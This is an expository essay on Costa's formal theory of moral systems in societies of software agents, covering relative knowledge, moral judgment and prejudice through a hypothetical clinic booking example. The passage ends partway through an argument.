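# Aligning the moral systems of artificial agent societies with the moral views of the humans around them

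## What an agent society and a moral system are

An agent society is a lasting, organized group of software agents that deal with one another under shared norms. Its moral system consists of the norms about right and wrong in those dealings, the values behind them, and what the members know about them. The study of such systems belongs to the field of normative multi-agent systems, which held its first symposium in 2005 and draws on sociology, philosophy and law.

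In *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* (2016), Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa argued that an agent society that stands alone can develop its moral system without regard to anything outside it. An embedded society, one whose members interact with humans or whose acts affect them, has to take into account how the people around it judge conduct and what those people believe to be true. Costa makes this claim in a few paragraphs and devotes most of the paper to the underlying concepts.

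### Agents and agent societies

The usual definition of a software agent, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, is a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there on its own to meet its design objectives. Acting on its own means that the agent controls its behaviour and its internal state. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen repeat this definition in their introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). An intelligent agent also reacts to its environment, takes initiative and interacts with other agents. A stronger notion of agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions.

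Many agents act for a person or organization, called the agent's principal. Christian Hahn, Bettina Fley and Michael Florian, in the same proceedings, describe electronic marketplaces where agents trade goods and services on behalf of customers and providers.

Several agents that interact in a shared environment form a multi-agent system. Costa reserves the word "society" for a multi-agent system with four further features:

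- openness: agents can freely enter and leave;
- organization: the system works through a settled arrangement of conducts, some by single agents and some by groups;
- persistence: that organization outlasts the particular agents who come and go;
- situatedness: the society operates in a definite physical environment, with objects that the agents can use.

A batch of agents that a company starts for one afternoon's task and then shuts down is not a society in this sense. Because a society is open and persistent, its order cannot be contained in any one agent's program. Agents that join later, perhaps written by other programmers, enter an order that already exists.

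Conduct here means either a behaviour that an agent or group performs, considered apart from everyone else, or their part in an interaction. When two agents exchange something, for example, the exchange is an interaction and each agent's part in it is a conduct. An observer can therefore approve of one agent's conduct in the exchange and disapprove of the other's.

### The clinic example

In a hypothetical example, a clinic serves patients from two communities. Each patient has a software agent that books appointments, so the patient is that agent's principal. People in community A believe that whoever asked first should go first, while people in community B believe the sickest should. The agents have started trading slots with each other for later favours, though nobody told them to. If an agent takes a slot and never returns the favour, the others soon stop trading with it.

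Suppose one agent's patient no longer needs a Thursday morning slot, and three other patients want it. One, from community A, asked first, on Monday. Another, from community B, asked on Wednesday and is the most ill. The third asked on Tuesday and has a sore knee, but gets the slot because the agent giving it up owed that patient's agent a favour. People in A will think the clinic should have given the slot to the patient who asked first, while people in B will think it should have gone to the patient who is most ill.

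The group meets Costa's conditions. Agents join when their patients register and leave when those patients move away. Booking and trading follow a settled pattern that would continue even if every agent that began it were replaced. The group is also based in a physical place, with consulting rooms and doctors' hours to allot.

### Norms and values

A norm is a social rule that defines what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community in different situations. Norms can work without being written down, as do the rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation (Setman and Kelly, 2020).

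*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) adds two further conditions. First, norms regulate dealings between an individual and others, so an individual alone can have habits but no norms. Second, it must be possible to break a norm. If a railway installs a gate that opens only to a valid ticket, a physical obstacle replaces the norm. Obligations can seldom be replaced in this way, because no gate can make an autonomous agent perform an action. Incentives and deterrents can encourage the agent to comply, but it may still decide not to.

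The volume also gives a schema from the philosophers Raimo Tuomela and Maj Bonnevier-Tuomela, in which an individual of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. Under Community A's rule, for example, a booking agent (F) at the clinic (G) ought to let a free slot go to the patient who asked first (T) whenever several patients want it (C). Community B's rule differs only in T, so the two rules conflict over the same slot.

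Values are more general. Andrighetto and colleagues describe them as high-level standards people use to judge how important their other attitudes are, and a moral norm as a rule for dealings between people that promotes a shared value when they follow it. Community A's rule plausibly promotes equal treatment, and community B's rule plausibly promotes the relief of suffering. Both communities may well hold both values but rank them differently. The volume illustrates a clash between values with a bystander at a burning house, who cannot both go in to save the victim and stay out to save his own life. The agents can work out who gets the Thursday slot from a norm, but not from a value alone.

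Costa, citing the sociologist Émile Durkheim, defines a moral system as the norms and values about the conducts possible in a society, together with any knowledge available about those conducts, norms and values. The clinic agents' moral system, for example, includes both the rule that one repays favours and their knowledge of who owes what to whom, without which no agent could apply the rule. Agents differ in what they know, so Costa's formal account begins with knowledge from a point of view.

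### Moral norms, laws and conventions

Not every norm in a society is a moral one. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in *General Theory of Law and State*, distinguishes law from morality by the kind of reaction a breach brings. Both forbid murder, but the law does so by designating someone to apply a definite measure of coercion to the murderer, while morality only requires that people not kill. Neighbours may shun a murderer, and fear of their disapproval may keep many people from killing, but their reaction is not socially organized.

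An authority makes laws, writes them down and publishes them, and courts enforce them. A convention, as Andrighetto and colleagues use the word, is a generally accepted standard, often a custom, that people pass on informally and back with light sanctions or none. Regular behaviour is not necessarily a convention, since everybody eats and sleeps and neither is one. A rule can belong to more than one category. Driving on the left in Britain, for example, was a convention that later became law as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, philosophers who analyse norms with game theory see both conventions and social norms as patterns sustained by self-fulfilling expectations, and they tell the two apart by the expectations involved.

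A statute requiring the clinic's staff to keep booking records would be a law. If all the agents write times in 24-hour format, that is a convention, because another format would have worked as well. The rules of communities A and B are moral norms, because their followers think it matters which rule the clinic adopts.

Trading favours is harder to classify. It may have begun as a convention for filling gaps in the calendar, but the agents now exclude partners that do not return favours, which looks like an informal sanction. The practice also determines which patient waits, so patients will judge it morally however the agents classify it.

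### Kelsen's separation of structure from content

Costa models his theory of moral systems on Kelsen's theory of legal ones, and the debt is specific. Kelsen wanted to know what makes a norm valid, by which he meant binding. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, Kelsen answers by tracing a chain of authorizations:

1. A court's sentence is binding because the judge issued it under a criminal statute.
2. The statute is binding because a legislature passed it under a constitution.
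3. The constitution may rest on an older constitution, but the series ends with a historically first one.
4. No earlier norm authorizes that first constitution. Anyone who treats the law as binding has to presuppose that one ought to behave as it prescribes.

Kelsen calls this last presupposition the basic norm. He cannot replace it with a fact, such as an assembly's vote, because nothing about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

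The chain concerns only how norms come about. A law against selling alcohol is valid if the competent body passed it in the prescribed way. "Legal norms may have any kind of content," Kelsen writes. A theorist can thus describe how a legal order creates, applies and repeals its norms without judging whether they are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* gives Kelsen's example of an anarchist who teaches law and can expound it as a system of valid norms without approving of it. It also gives the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a Catholic priest who is an expert in Jewish law and can argue about what it requires without accepting it.

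Costa wants to treat the morality of agents in the same way, by studying the structure and operation of moral systems and not the content of their norms and values. Such an analysis would set out which norms community A, community B and the agents each hold, and who blames whom under them, but it would not settle who should have had the Thursday slot. Costa accepts this limit, and writes at the end of the paper that whoever designs the moral system of an actual society must also define its content.

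Kelsen's own view of morality limits the analogy. He regarded law as a dynamic system, in which people with the authority to do so create norms through acts of will. He regarded morality as a static system, whose norms follow from the content of a basic norm, as the particular follows from the general. For example, one can infer from "love your neighbour" that one should help a neighbour in need, without a legislature having to act. In a static system, a norm is valid because of its content, so a theorist who sets content aside can no longer explain why the norm binds. Costa can therefore adopt the priest's stance of describing a moral system without endorsing it, but not the thesis that any content may be binding. The fact that the agents have a norm of repaying favours gives the patients no reason to accept that norm.

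Kelsen thought morality had no firmer basis than law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that every "ought", including moral ones, is valid only from the point of view of those who presuppose the relevant basic norm. On that view, the agents' practice may be valid for the agents and invalid for community A, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge between them. Many philosophers reject this view of morality.

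### Norms that nobody wrote down

The theory took shape in a field where designers usually wrote the norms, so anyone who wanted to know a society's norms could look them up. An early example of such norms is the "social laws" that Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 1992, which restrict each agent's options so that agents do not get in one another's way, much as traffic rules do for drivers. One definition that Andrighetto and colleagues discuss requires a normative multi-agent system to represent its norms explicitly, and on the strict reading each agent must store them as statements. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen observe in the AISB proceedings that designers can even program artificial agents never to break a norm, which nobody can do with humans.

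Today's agents mostly run on large language models, programs that learn to understand and produce language from large amounts of text. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, distinguishes two ways values get into such agents. In the top-down approach, designers choose an ethical framework and build it in. In the bottom-up approach, the system derives values from data about human behaviour and adjusts them in response to feedback. Designers then don't have to specify every rule, but the system can pick up biases from the data. Zeng and colleagues add that values can also arise from agents' interactions with one another, and that new forms of organization may inherit or transform these values.

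Language-model agents learn much of what they treat as acceptable from human text, and few of those norms are stated anywhere as explicit rules. Designers also give the agents written instructions. This is true of both booking agents and the members of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

An observer of such a society has to infer its norms from the agents' behaviour, which is rarely enough to identify them. Agents that return favours may be following a norm of reciprocity, reproducing a pattern common in human writing, or only keeping their partners willing to trade. Kelsen faced a similar difficulty with customary law, which grows out of what people generally do and has no legislator. He held that custom creates law only where the people who follow it consider themselves bound by some norm. An outside observer cannot easily establish whether a language-model agent considers itself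 bound by anything.

Learning from human text also gives these societies human moral ideas from the start. The training data for the clinic agents' models will have included "first come, first served", the rule that the worst cases go first, and a good deal about returning favours. The practice the agents settle on may still not match the views of the patients at this particular clinic.

Thursday's trade followed the agents' own norms, because one agent owed a favour and repaid it. But the patient who asked first and the patient who was most ill each have a complaint that has nothing to do with favours. Should we judge what the agents did only by their own norms?

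## How agents know things from a point of view

Nobody can judge the Thursday trade without knowing that it was a trade. The two agents that made the deal have a record of the favour, but the agent of the patient who asked on Monday (the Monday agent) has access only to a shared calendar, which shows the slot passing from one patient to another. Costa therefore begins with a formal account of what each agent knows, drawn mostly from computer science.

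### Knowledge in a network of computers

Engineers who design networks often talk about what a computer knows. For instance, they say that a sender knows its message arrived once it has received an acknowledgement, and can then delete its copy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave this way of talking an exact meaning.

No computer in a network has access to the state of the whole. Each has only a local history, which consists of the state it started in and the messages it has sent and received since. Halpern and Moses define knowledge from these histories:

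1. List every state that the whole network could be in at some moment. These are the global states.
2. Give each computer a view in each global state. The view can depend only on the computer's local history.
3. Call two global states indistinguishable to a computer if it has the same view in both.
4. A computer knows p in a given state if p is true in every state that it cannot distinguish from that one.

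The same definition works for software agents. The Monday agent's view is the calendar. It knows which patient now has the Thursday slot, because that patient has the slot in every state that fits the calendar. It doesn't know whether the doctor is running late, because the calendar would look the same either way.

On this definition, an agent can know only what is true. The actual state is always among the states the agent cannot distinguish from it, so if the agent knows p, p must be true in the actual state. Halpern and Moses call this the knowledge axiom and note that philosophers usually use it to tell knowledge from belief.

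Under this definition, agents also know things they have never worked out. An agent with a ledger of 300 favours knows which agent owes the most, even if it has never added up the entries. Costa calls this an observational notion of knowledge and contrasts it with one in which an agent knows p only if p is in its knowledge base. The observational notion suits language-model agents because an analyst can apply it by establishing what information reaches each agent, without finding stored facts inside the model. But it overstates what agents know. For example, it implies that an agent that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't.

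### The external observer

Costa carries the definition over to agent societies. A global state is a pair s = (γ, t), where γ is a configuration of the society and t is a moment in time. An external observer, O, determines which global states there are. O is an idealized onlooker with access to every detail of the society, and also supplies a truth function, v_O, which makes each basic proposition true or false in each state. For each agent i, a relation ~i links the states that i cannot distinguish. Together these make up the society's epistemic structure, in which agent i's knowledge of a basic proposition p comes out as:

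```
i knows p in s   if and only if   v_O(s', p) = true
                                  for every s' with s ~i s'
```

Suppose only two states are possible at the clinic. In state 1, the agent giving up the Thursday slot hands it to another agent in return for an earlier favour. In state 2, it releases the slot to the calendar, and the other agent books it in the usual way. The observer counts an exchange for a favour as a trade, so "a trade occurred" is true in state 1 and false in state 2. The calendar is identical in both, so the Monday agent doesn't know in either state whether a trade occurred.

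Costa calls the observer's description objective because the observer stands outside the society and the description is complete. But it is complete only from the point of view of the observer, O, which Costa marks by attaching an O to the set of states and the truth function. He calls this external relativity, meaning that what an agent is said to know depends on what O observes and on which states O decided to distinguish.

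Suppose the observer's states record who asked for a slot and when, but not how ill the patients are. Two situations that differ only in which patient is sickest are then the same state, so no truth function can make "the sickest patient had to wait" true in one and false in the other. Community B's complaint about Thursday depends on that difference, while Community A's depends on the order of requests, which the states do record. The observer could therefore leave out B's concern just by choosing what the states record, without making any moral judgment.

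Costa's explanation of the relation ~i is circular. He writes that an agent cannot distinguish two states when its knowledge about the society is the same in both, but he also defines the agent's knowledge in terms of the states it cannot distinguish. Halpern and Moses avoid the problem by starting with local histories, which an analyst can list before saying anything about knowledge. Costa's account works if one starts the same way, as the clinic example does by defining the Monday agent's view as the calendar.

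### A truth function for each agent

So far the observer alone decides what is true. Costa's main change is to give every agent its own truth function, an idea he had tried out in an earlier paper, *Epistemic Relativism in Agent Societies* (2011). That paper describes knowledge as something societies construct under particular historical conditions, so what one society has established may differ from what another has. Costa called that model preliminary. In the 2016 version, nothing in the formalism ties an agent's truth function to what its society has established.

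The new function v_i gives the truth value that agent i assigns to each basic proposition in each state. Agent i also has its own relation of indistinguishability, ~Ri. Relative knowledge then has the same form as before:

```
i relatively knows p in s   if and only if   v_i(s', p) = true

for every s' with s ~Ri s'
```

This is internal relativity, in which each agent decides for itself what is true. Costa leaves the set of states with the observer to keep what he calls a minimally objective connection between the agents' different truth functions. Some philosophers hold a comparable view of truth in general. *New Age Relativism and Epistemic Possibility* (Wright, 2007) describes a version in which the truth of an utterance depends partly on the context from which someone assesses it.

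Now suppose the Monday agent does not count an exchange of favours as a trade, perhaps because it thinks a trade needs a payment. Nobody paid anything in either state, so its own truth function makes "a trade occurred" false in both.

| | State 1: slot given in return for a favour | State 2: slot released and rebooked |
|---|---|---|
| "A trade occurred", for the observer | true | false |
| "A trade occurred", for the Monday agent | false | false |
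| What the agent knows, by the observer's truth function | neither that a trade occurred nor that none did | neither that a trade occurred nor that none did |
| What the agent relatively knows | that no trade occurred | that no trade occurred |

In state 1, then, the Monday agent relatively "knows" something that is false according to the observer.

The agent differs from the observer in what information it has and in how it uses the word "trade", and correcting one difference would not correct the other. If the clinic gave it the record of favours, it could tell the two states apart, but it would still hold that no trade had occurred in either. If it adopted the observer's use of "trade" but still had only the calendar, it would stop claiming to know that no trade had occurred, but it still would not know that one had.

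### Is relative knowledge knowledge?

By Halpern and Moses's standard, relative knowledge is belief. When a way of ascribing facts to a computer breaks the knowledge axiom, they say that the computer believes those facts. Relative knowledge does obey a version of the axiom, since whatever an agent relatively knows is true according to that agent. But the agent can still be wrong, because its own truth function determines what counts as true.

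The choice between "knows" and "believes" can affect what people do. If the Monday agent tells its patient that it knows nobody traded the slot, the patient will probably consider the matter settled. If the patient hears only that the agent believes this, they have a reason to check. Costa can reply that he is describing an agent's own point of view, from which people don't usually separate what they know from what they firmly believe. That describes the agent fairly, but other people still need a word for beliefs that are also true.

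An agent's relative knowledge can be false without anything inside the society ever exposing the error. Halpern and Moses analyse this possibility as internal knowledge consistency. A set of beliefs has this property if all the beliefs would be true in some restricted set of the system's possible histories, and everything that any member could ever observe also occurs somewhere in that set. Suppose all the booking agents believe that the clinic's severity scores are accurate, and the scores are their only information about illness. Everything they observe could also have happened in a clinic with accurate scores, so they will never find evidence against their belief. A patient whose score is wrong could supply that evidence, if the agents have a way to receive it.

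It is also unclear what kind of difference a truth function represents. In *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*, Halpern and Kets (2014) use a very similar model, where agents share a set of states but each has its own truth assignment. They interpret the differences as ambiguity, meaning that two agents use the same sentence for different events, much as one person may see a smile as friendly and another may see hidden contempt in it. On that reading, the Monday agent just uses "trade" more narrowly than the observer does and is not mistaken about Thursday.

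Halpern and Kets then prove that separate truth assignments are unnecessary, in the sense that the same formulas are valid whether or not the agents interpret sentences alike. For agents who realize that others may read a sentence differently, the proof makes one copy of every state for each agent. Sentences in an agent's copies have the truth values that agent would give them, and each agent assigns probability only to its own copies, so a single truth assignment works for all the agents.

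Halpern and Kets also describe a simpler method, naming the interpreter in the sentence. "A trade occurred, as the observer uses the word" is true in state 1, and "a trade occurred, as the Monday agent uses the word" is false there, so one description can include both without contradiction. They proved their theorem for a logic of probabilistic belief, and it fails for some narrower classes of model, for example when aware agents must also start from the same prior probabilities. They still think it useful to model ambiguity directly. But naming the interpreter works just as well for what a single agent relatively knows in Costa's structure, so differences of meaning give no reason to make truth itself relative.

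Costa's truth functions also cover errors, and the formalism doesn't distinguish them from differences of meaning. An agent might share the observer's definition of a trade and still misclassify this one. A clinic that wanted to fix the problem would need to know which had happened, because it would resolve a difference of meaning by agreeing on a vocabulary and an error by correcting the mistake.

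### Crediting another agent with knowledge

Agents also have to form a view of what other agents know. Costa's rule of internal assignment says when they may. In state s, agent i may assign knowledge of p to agent j if i can verify two things:

```
1.  From the observer's point of view, j knows p in s.
2.  From its own point of view, i relatively knows p in s.
```

Costa justifies the first condition by saying that it provides an objective point of comparison between different agents' assignments. But agent i does not occupy the observer's position, and the paper never explains how i could verify what holds there. If we dropped the word "verify" and required only that the first condition be true, the observer could say which assignments are correct, but the agents would have no procedure to follow.

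Another repair is to require that i know, in Halpern and Moses's sense, that j knows p. An agent can sometimes meet this requirement from its own point of view. For example, if two agents receive a confirmation that names both as recipients, and delivery to both is guaranteed, each knows that the other knows what it contains. The requirement is demanding, though, and an agent that meets it also knows p, because whatever j knows is true.

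Even where verification is possible, the rule covers only cases in which the viewpoints agree. The Tuesday agent, whose patient asked on Tuesday, received the Thursday slot. It took part in the deal and counts favours as trade, so in state 1 it knows that a trade occurred. The Monday agent may not credit it with this knowledge, because the Monday agent relatively knows the opposite and so fails the second condition. The Monday agent also may not say that a third agent, which also has only the calendar, knows that no trade occurred, because in state 1 that claim is false for the observer and so fails the first condition. An agent that works among people with different views needs a way to record what they take to be true, including things it thinks are false.

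Halpern and Kets offer two ways to do this. Both use belief, which means giving something probability 1. Suppose the Monday agent considers what the Tuesday agent believes about state 1. Under outermost scope, the Monday agent applies its own interpretation to the whole sentence. By that interpretation no trade occurred in any state, so it concludes that the Tuesday agent believes no trade occurred. An agent reasons this way if it has never considered that others might use the word differently. Under innermost scope, the Monday agent applies the Tuesday agent's interpretation to the description of the Tuesday agent's beliefs. It correctly concludes that the Tuesday agent believes a trade occurred, without changing its own view of what counts as a trade.

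### Externalization

An agent may also treat its own point of view as the objective one. Costa calls this externalization. The agent puts itself in the role of O and takes the following three statements to amount to the same thing:

```
From its own point of view, i relatively knows p in s.
p is true in s in the structure that i now treats as objective.
p is true in s from the observer's point of view.
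```

Only the first has to be true for an agent to externalize. Costa says an agent in this position takes itself for a superagent, with the power to determine what is true and false in the society.

If one agent externalizes "a trade occurred" and another externalizes "no trade occurred", both claim the observer's authority, and each can conclude that the other is objectively wrong. Costa calls this an objective contradiction. The observer's truth function gives every proposition exactly one value in each state, so at least one of the two agents must be mistaken, and in state 1 it is the Monday agent.

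Externalizing also seems to make the assignment rule easy to apply. An agent that treats its own viewpoint as O's can check the first condition by consulting itself. But it then loses the objective point of comparison that the condition was meant to provide.

### Can the observer settle a moral question?

The trade example concerns a matter of fact, which an onlooker with a complete record could settle once everyone had agreed on the meaning of "trade". Moral questions are harder to fit into the scheme. Costa writes moral norms as propositions too, so v_O should make "Booking agents are obliged to give a free slot to whoever asked first" true or false in each state, just as it does for "a trade occurred". Costa does not explain what would make such a norm true.

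On one reading, the observer reports which norms are in force. The proposition then needs a label naming the community, much as the word "trade" needed a label earlier. "Under community A's rule, booking agents are obliged to give the slot to whoever asked first" is true, and so is the corresponding statement about community B and the sickest patient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* presents philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of a similar move for claims about evidence, in which a relativist replaces "this information justifies that belief" with "according to the epistemic system I accept, this information justifies that belief".

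An observer who knows everything that people at the clinic think and do could make such reports, given a test for when a norm is in force. To report whether anyone broke a norm, the observer would also need a definition of compliance, which Costa deliberately leaves open. "First come, first served" is easy to check against the calendar, but checking "the sickest first" requires some way to judge whether a patient with a bad chest is sicker than one with a bad back.

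These reports are consistent with one another. A member of community B can agree that the Thursday slot should have gone to the Monday patient under A's rule and still think A's rule is bad. The communities disagree about the unlabeled claim of who should have had the slot.

On the other reading, the observer settles that dispute. Because v_O allows only one value per proposition, at least one community must then be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with Costa's stated aim of formalizing moral relativity. This reading also requires the observer to have more than a complete record of the facts, since, as Kelsen insisted, no "ought" follows from facts alone.

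The reporting interpretation fits better with Costa's decision to study the structure of moral systems without judging their content. Under this interpretation, an objective contradiction over a moral question means that two parties both claim the observer's authority, which does not imply that either is mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, and the formalism does not resolve that disagreement. For v_O to settle such questions, someone would have to supply a moral standard, and supplying community A's rule would make community B wrong about Thursday by definition.

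## How agents judge each other, and how moral contradictions arise

Once agents have a view of what happened on Thursday, they can praise or blame one another for it. Costa describes these judgments with the same formal tools he uses for knowledge. He treats norms, acts and judgments as propositions, and each agent has its own view of which ones are true.

### Four kinds of moral proposition

Costa distinguishes:

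- norms, which state that a class of agents must, may or must not perform a class of conducts;
- moral facts, which state that an agent has performed, is performing or will perform a conduct;
- moral judgments, which state that an agent assigns praise or blame to a moral fact;
- judgment rules, which state when an agent may make such a judgment.

The judgment rules take two forms:

```
If conduct c complies with norm n, and agent j performs c,
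then agent i may praise j for performing c.

If conduct c does not comply with norm n, and agent j performs c,
then agent i may blame j for performing c.
```

A group can replace an agent in any of these propositions, so a community can blame the booking agents collectively for their trading.

The rules permit judgments but never require them. An agent from community A may blame another for jumping the queue, but it doesn't have to.

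Costa doesn't define compliance, but in these rules it relates only a conduct and a norm. To apply the rules to "the sickest first", the description of the conduct therefore has to include how ill the other patients are. Permissions are also a problem because nobody can break one, so an agent could apparently earn praise just for doing something it was free to do.

### What a moral model contains

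An agent keeps its moral knowledge in a moral model, which Costa defines as five sets:

```
moral model = (agents, norms, judgment rules, facts, judgments)
```

The first set lists the agents and groups that the model covers. Each agent or group develops its own model and decides whom to include. The knowledge in a model is relative to the agent or group that holds it, so two agents can have different beliefs about which norms a third has adopted and what it did.

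Making a judgment changes the model. Suppose an agent from community A blames the Tuesday agent for taking the Thursday slot out of turn. It must already have the judgment rule that it applies. It then adds three things to its model, unless they are there already:

1. the Tuesday agent, to the set of agents;
2. the fact that the Tuesday agent took the slot out of turn, to the set of facts;
3. its own act of blaming, to the set of judgments.

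This procedure keeps the norms and judgment rules the same, so it doesn't explain how an agent learns a norm or gives one up. It also doesn't check the facts, so if the agent has misread the order of requests, the error enters the model along with the judgment.

Costa requires every judgment in a model to also be one of the model's facts. Agents can therefore judge an act of blame like any other conduct. Suppose the clinic adopts a norm against blaming an agent before looking at the patients' severity scores. If the agent from community A blamed someone without looking, another agent may blame it for doing so, and a third may judge that second judgment. A society can use such norms to restrain unfair blame. The rules of communities A and B are only about slots, so on their own they give nobody grounds to criticize a judgment.

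### From conflicting norms to contradictory judgments

Costa defines a moral conflict as a case where one rule permits or requires conduct that another rule forbids. A moral contradiction is a clash between judgments that arises from such a conflict.

Suppose a patient at the clinic cancels an appointment and two others want the slot. One, from community A, asked first and has a rash. The other, from community B, asked two days later and has pneumonia. The agent of the patient who cancelled (the releasing agent) gives the slot to the patient with pneumonia.

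Both communities' rules are obligations, so neither explicitly forbids what the other requires. They conflict because there is only one free slot, and with two the agent could have followed both rules. If the agent has to give the only slot to whoever asked first, it is not allowed to give that slot to anyone else.

| | Community A's model | Community B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | a free slot goes to whoever asked first | a free slot goes to whoever is most ill |
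| Fact | the agent gave the slot to the patient with pneumonia | the agent gave the slot to the patient with pneumonia |
| Does the act comply? | no | yes |
| Judgment | blame | praise |

Members of a community can also make conflicting judgments when they share the same norms. Two members of community B might disagree about which of two patients is sicker, so one praises the agent and the other blames it. This isn't a moral contradiction in Costa's sense, because both apply the same rule, and a doctor could settle the disagreement by examining the patients.

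According to Costa, a moral contradiction becomes objective only when both communities externalize, meaning that each treats its own point of view as the objective one. Judgments that refer only to each community's own rule are compatible. If only community A externalizes, it says that an agent really did wrong, but community B claims only that the agent kept B's rule, which A can accept. The two contradict each other once B also claims that the agent really did right.

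People rarely add "by our community's rule" when they blame someone. A patient who complains that the agent gave away her turn usually means that it wronged her, which is a stronger claim than saying it broke a local custom. If so, most moral contradictions between the clinic's patients will be objective in Costa's sense from the start.

### What praise and blame leave out

An agent that serves both communities might adopt both of their norms, but a moral model doesn't rank norms by importance. Under Costa's rules, the agent could then praise the releasing agent for helping the sickest patient and also blame it for ignoring the queue.

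Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, split judgment into two steps. An agent first uses its values and moral rules to identify which actions are moral (the goodness process). It then applies a ranked list of ethical principles to decide which action is right, given what is possible, what it wants and what is moral (the rightness process).

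They illustrate the second step with a case based on the philosopher Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A man is hiding in a friend's house. A killer asks the friend where he is, and threatens to kill the friend if he does not cooperate. The friend can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. His moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants no trouble with the killer. He ranks three principles in this order:

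1. Follow the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a bad effect only under certain conditions, for example that the bad effect is not the means to the good one.
2. Avoid any action that a moral rule forbids.
3. Do any possible action that a moral rule or a desire supports.

Cointe and colleagues count telling the truth and refusing as both consistent with the first principle, while lying breaches it. Only refusing also satisfies the second principle, so it is the right action. An agent at the clinic could likewise rank a principle about relieving suffering above one about queues, and would then reach a single verdict on the releasing agent.

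The verdict depends on how the principles are written. Telling a killer where to find his victim surprisingly passes the test of double effect, and Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the principles need more precise definitions.

Their model also separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about standards. A judge can use its own beliefs and standards, which they call blind judgment, or replace some or all of them with those of the agent it judges. In their demonstration program, Robin Hood thinks it moral to be generous to the poor and believes Paul is the only poor person around. Little John gives money to Peter. Judging blindly, Robin Hood finds this unethical, because he would have given the money to Paul. When the program replaces his beliefs with those of Little John, who thinks Peter is poor and Paul is rich, he finds the same act ethical.

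This distinction would be useful at the clinic. Suppose an incorrect severity score leads an agent to give a slot to a patient who is not the most ill. A judge from community B that evaluates the choice using the agent's own beliefs will see that the agent was trying to follow B's rule and needs a correct score.

The program's judgments are also harsh, because it counts an action as ethical only if no available action satisfies a higher-ranked principle. Robin Hood would therefore judge Little John unethical for doing nothing, just as he does for giving to the wrong man. Cointe and colleagues say their model has no degrees of rightfulness, and they plan to measure how far an action is from being right. A fully informed judgment also requires complete access to the other agent's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, which language-model agents seldom store in explicit form.

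Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier adapted the judgment process for financial agents that trade assets according to their stakeholders' moral preferences. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that use such a process to guide their cooperation. Each agent computes an image of how ethically the others behave.

*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes a psychological model of blame that starts when someone notices that a norm has been broken. The person then asks whether a particular agent caused the breach, whether the agent did it intentionally and, if so, for what reasons. Selfish or vengeful reasons increase the blame, while self-defence or the pursuit of a greater good usually reduces it.

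Judgments under Costa's second rule depend only on whether an agent performed a conduct and whether that conduct complied with a norm, so community A can blame the releasing agent equally whether it wanted to help a patient with pneumonia, misread the calendar or took a bribe. Under the model that Boissier and colleagues describe, A could blame the agent much less if it wanted to help the patient than if it took a bribe. A and B would still disagree about the queue, but A might accept that the agent meant well.

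### Why an agent accepts a norm

A moral model lists the norms that agents have adopted but doesn't explain why. Costa later addressed this by formalizing the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of the morality that regulates exchanges between people. Piaget's explanation starts from respect for the other person. The Centre Jean Piaget's description of his book *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant* distinguishes mutual respect between peers, which develops through cooperation, from unilateral respect, which involves coercion.

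Unilateral respect goes with a heteronomous morality, in which people obey rules from someone above them. Mutual respect goes with an autonomous morality of reciprocity, in which the participants treat the rules as their own. The booking agents' practice of returning favours looks more autonomous, since nobody imposed it on them. If the clinic's manager ordered them to follow the queue, that rule would look more heteronomous. Even if the agents don't have anything that should be called respect, the distinction still describes where a rule comes from and who can change it.

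Costa's formalization assumes that the participants in an exchange agree about whether they are equals. If they disagree, he expects a conflict sooner or later, which they resolve by ending the interaction or by changing the morality that regulates it. The 2016 definitions do not cover this source of conflict. For example, the manager and the agents might agree that repaying favours is good and still disagree about whether the agents may make rules for the calendar. *Interactional Moral Systems* (da Rocha Costa and Coelho, 2019) offers a related model of social mechanisms for the moral regulation of exchanges in agent societies.

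### Judging an agent by its group

An agent can also judge another by what it thinks the other's group usually does. Costa adds a sixth component to the moral model for this, which pairs a group with a set of conducts that the modeler considers typical of its members. He calls this set the group's assigned identity, and the group need not see itself that way.

Moral prejudice then works by substitution. The judge replaces what the agent did with what members of its group supposedly do, and judges the agent for that. Suppose an agent from community A believes that agents from community B exaggerate their patients' symptoms, and one of B's agents correctly reports a fever:

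```
Actual conduct:       reports a fever of 39.5 °C, correctly
Assigned identity:    agents from community B exaggerate symptoms
Substituted conduct:  exaggerates symptoms
Norm:                 booking agents must not exaggerate symptoms
Judgment:             blame
```

Community B also disapproves of exaggeration, so the norms do not conflict here, and this clash is not a moral contradiction as Costa defines it. A thermometer could show that the report was correct, but this would help only if the judge looked at the actual report, which the substitution prevents.

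A favourable stereotype causes the opposite error. If everyone thinks A's agents are honest, one of them can exaggerate a symptom and still get praise for honesty.

An assigned identity can be accurate as a statistic. If eight in ten of B's agents did exaggerate, the clinic would have a reason to check their reports more often, but not to blame the two in ten that were honest.

### Does every judgment rest on a class?

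Costa makes a much stronger claim in the introduction to the paper, where he says that all moral judgments of individuals are prejudiced. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent learns about another agent's morality piece by piece, by observing it.
2. Its model of the other agent is therefore always incomplete.
3. An incomplete model cannot fully distinguish that agent from others that are morally similar.
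4. The model is therefore a model of a class of agents.
5. Anyone who uses it to judge the individual assumes that the individual fits the class in full, which is a prejudice.

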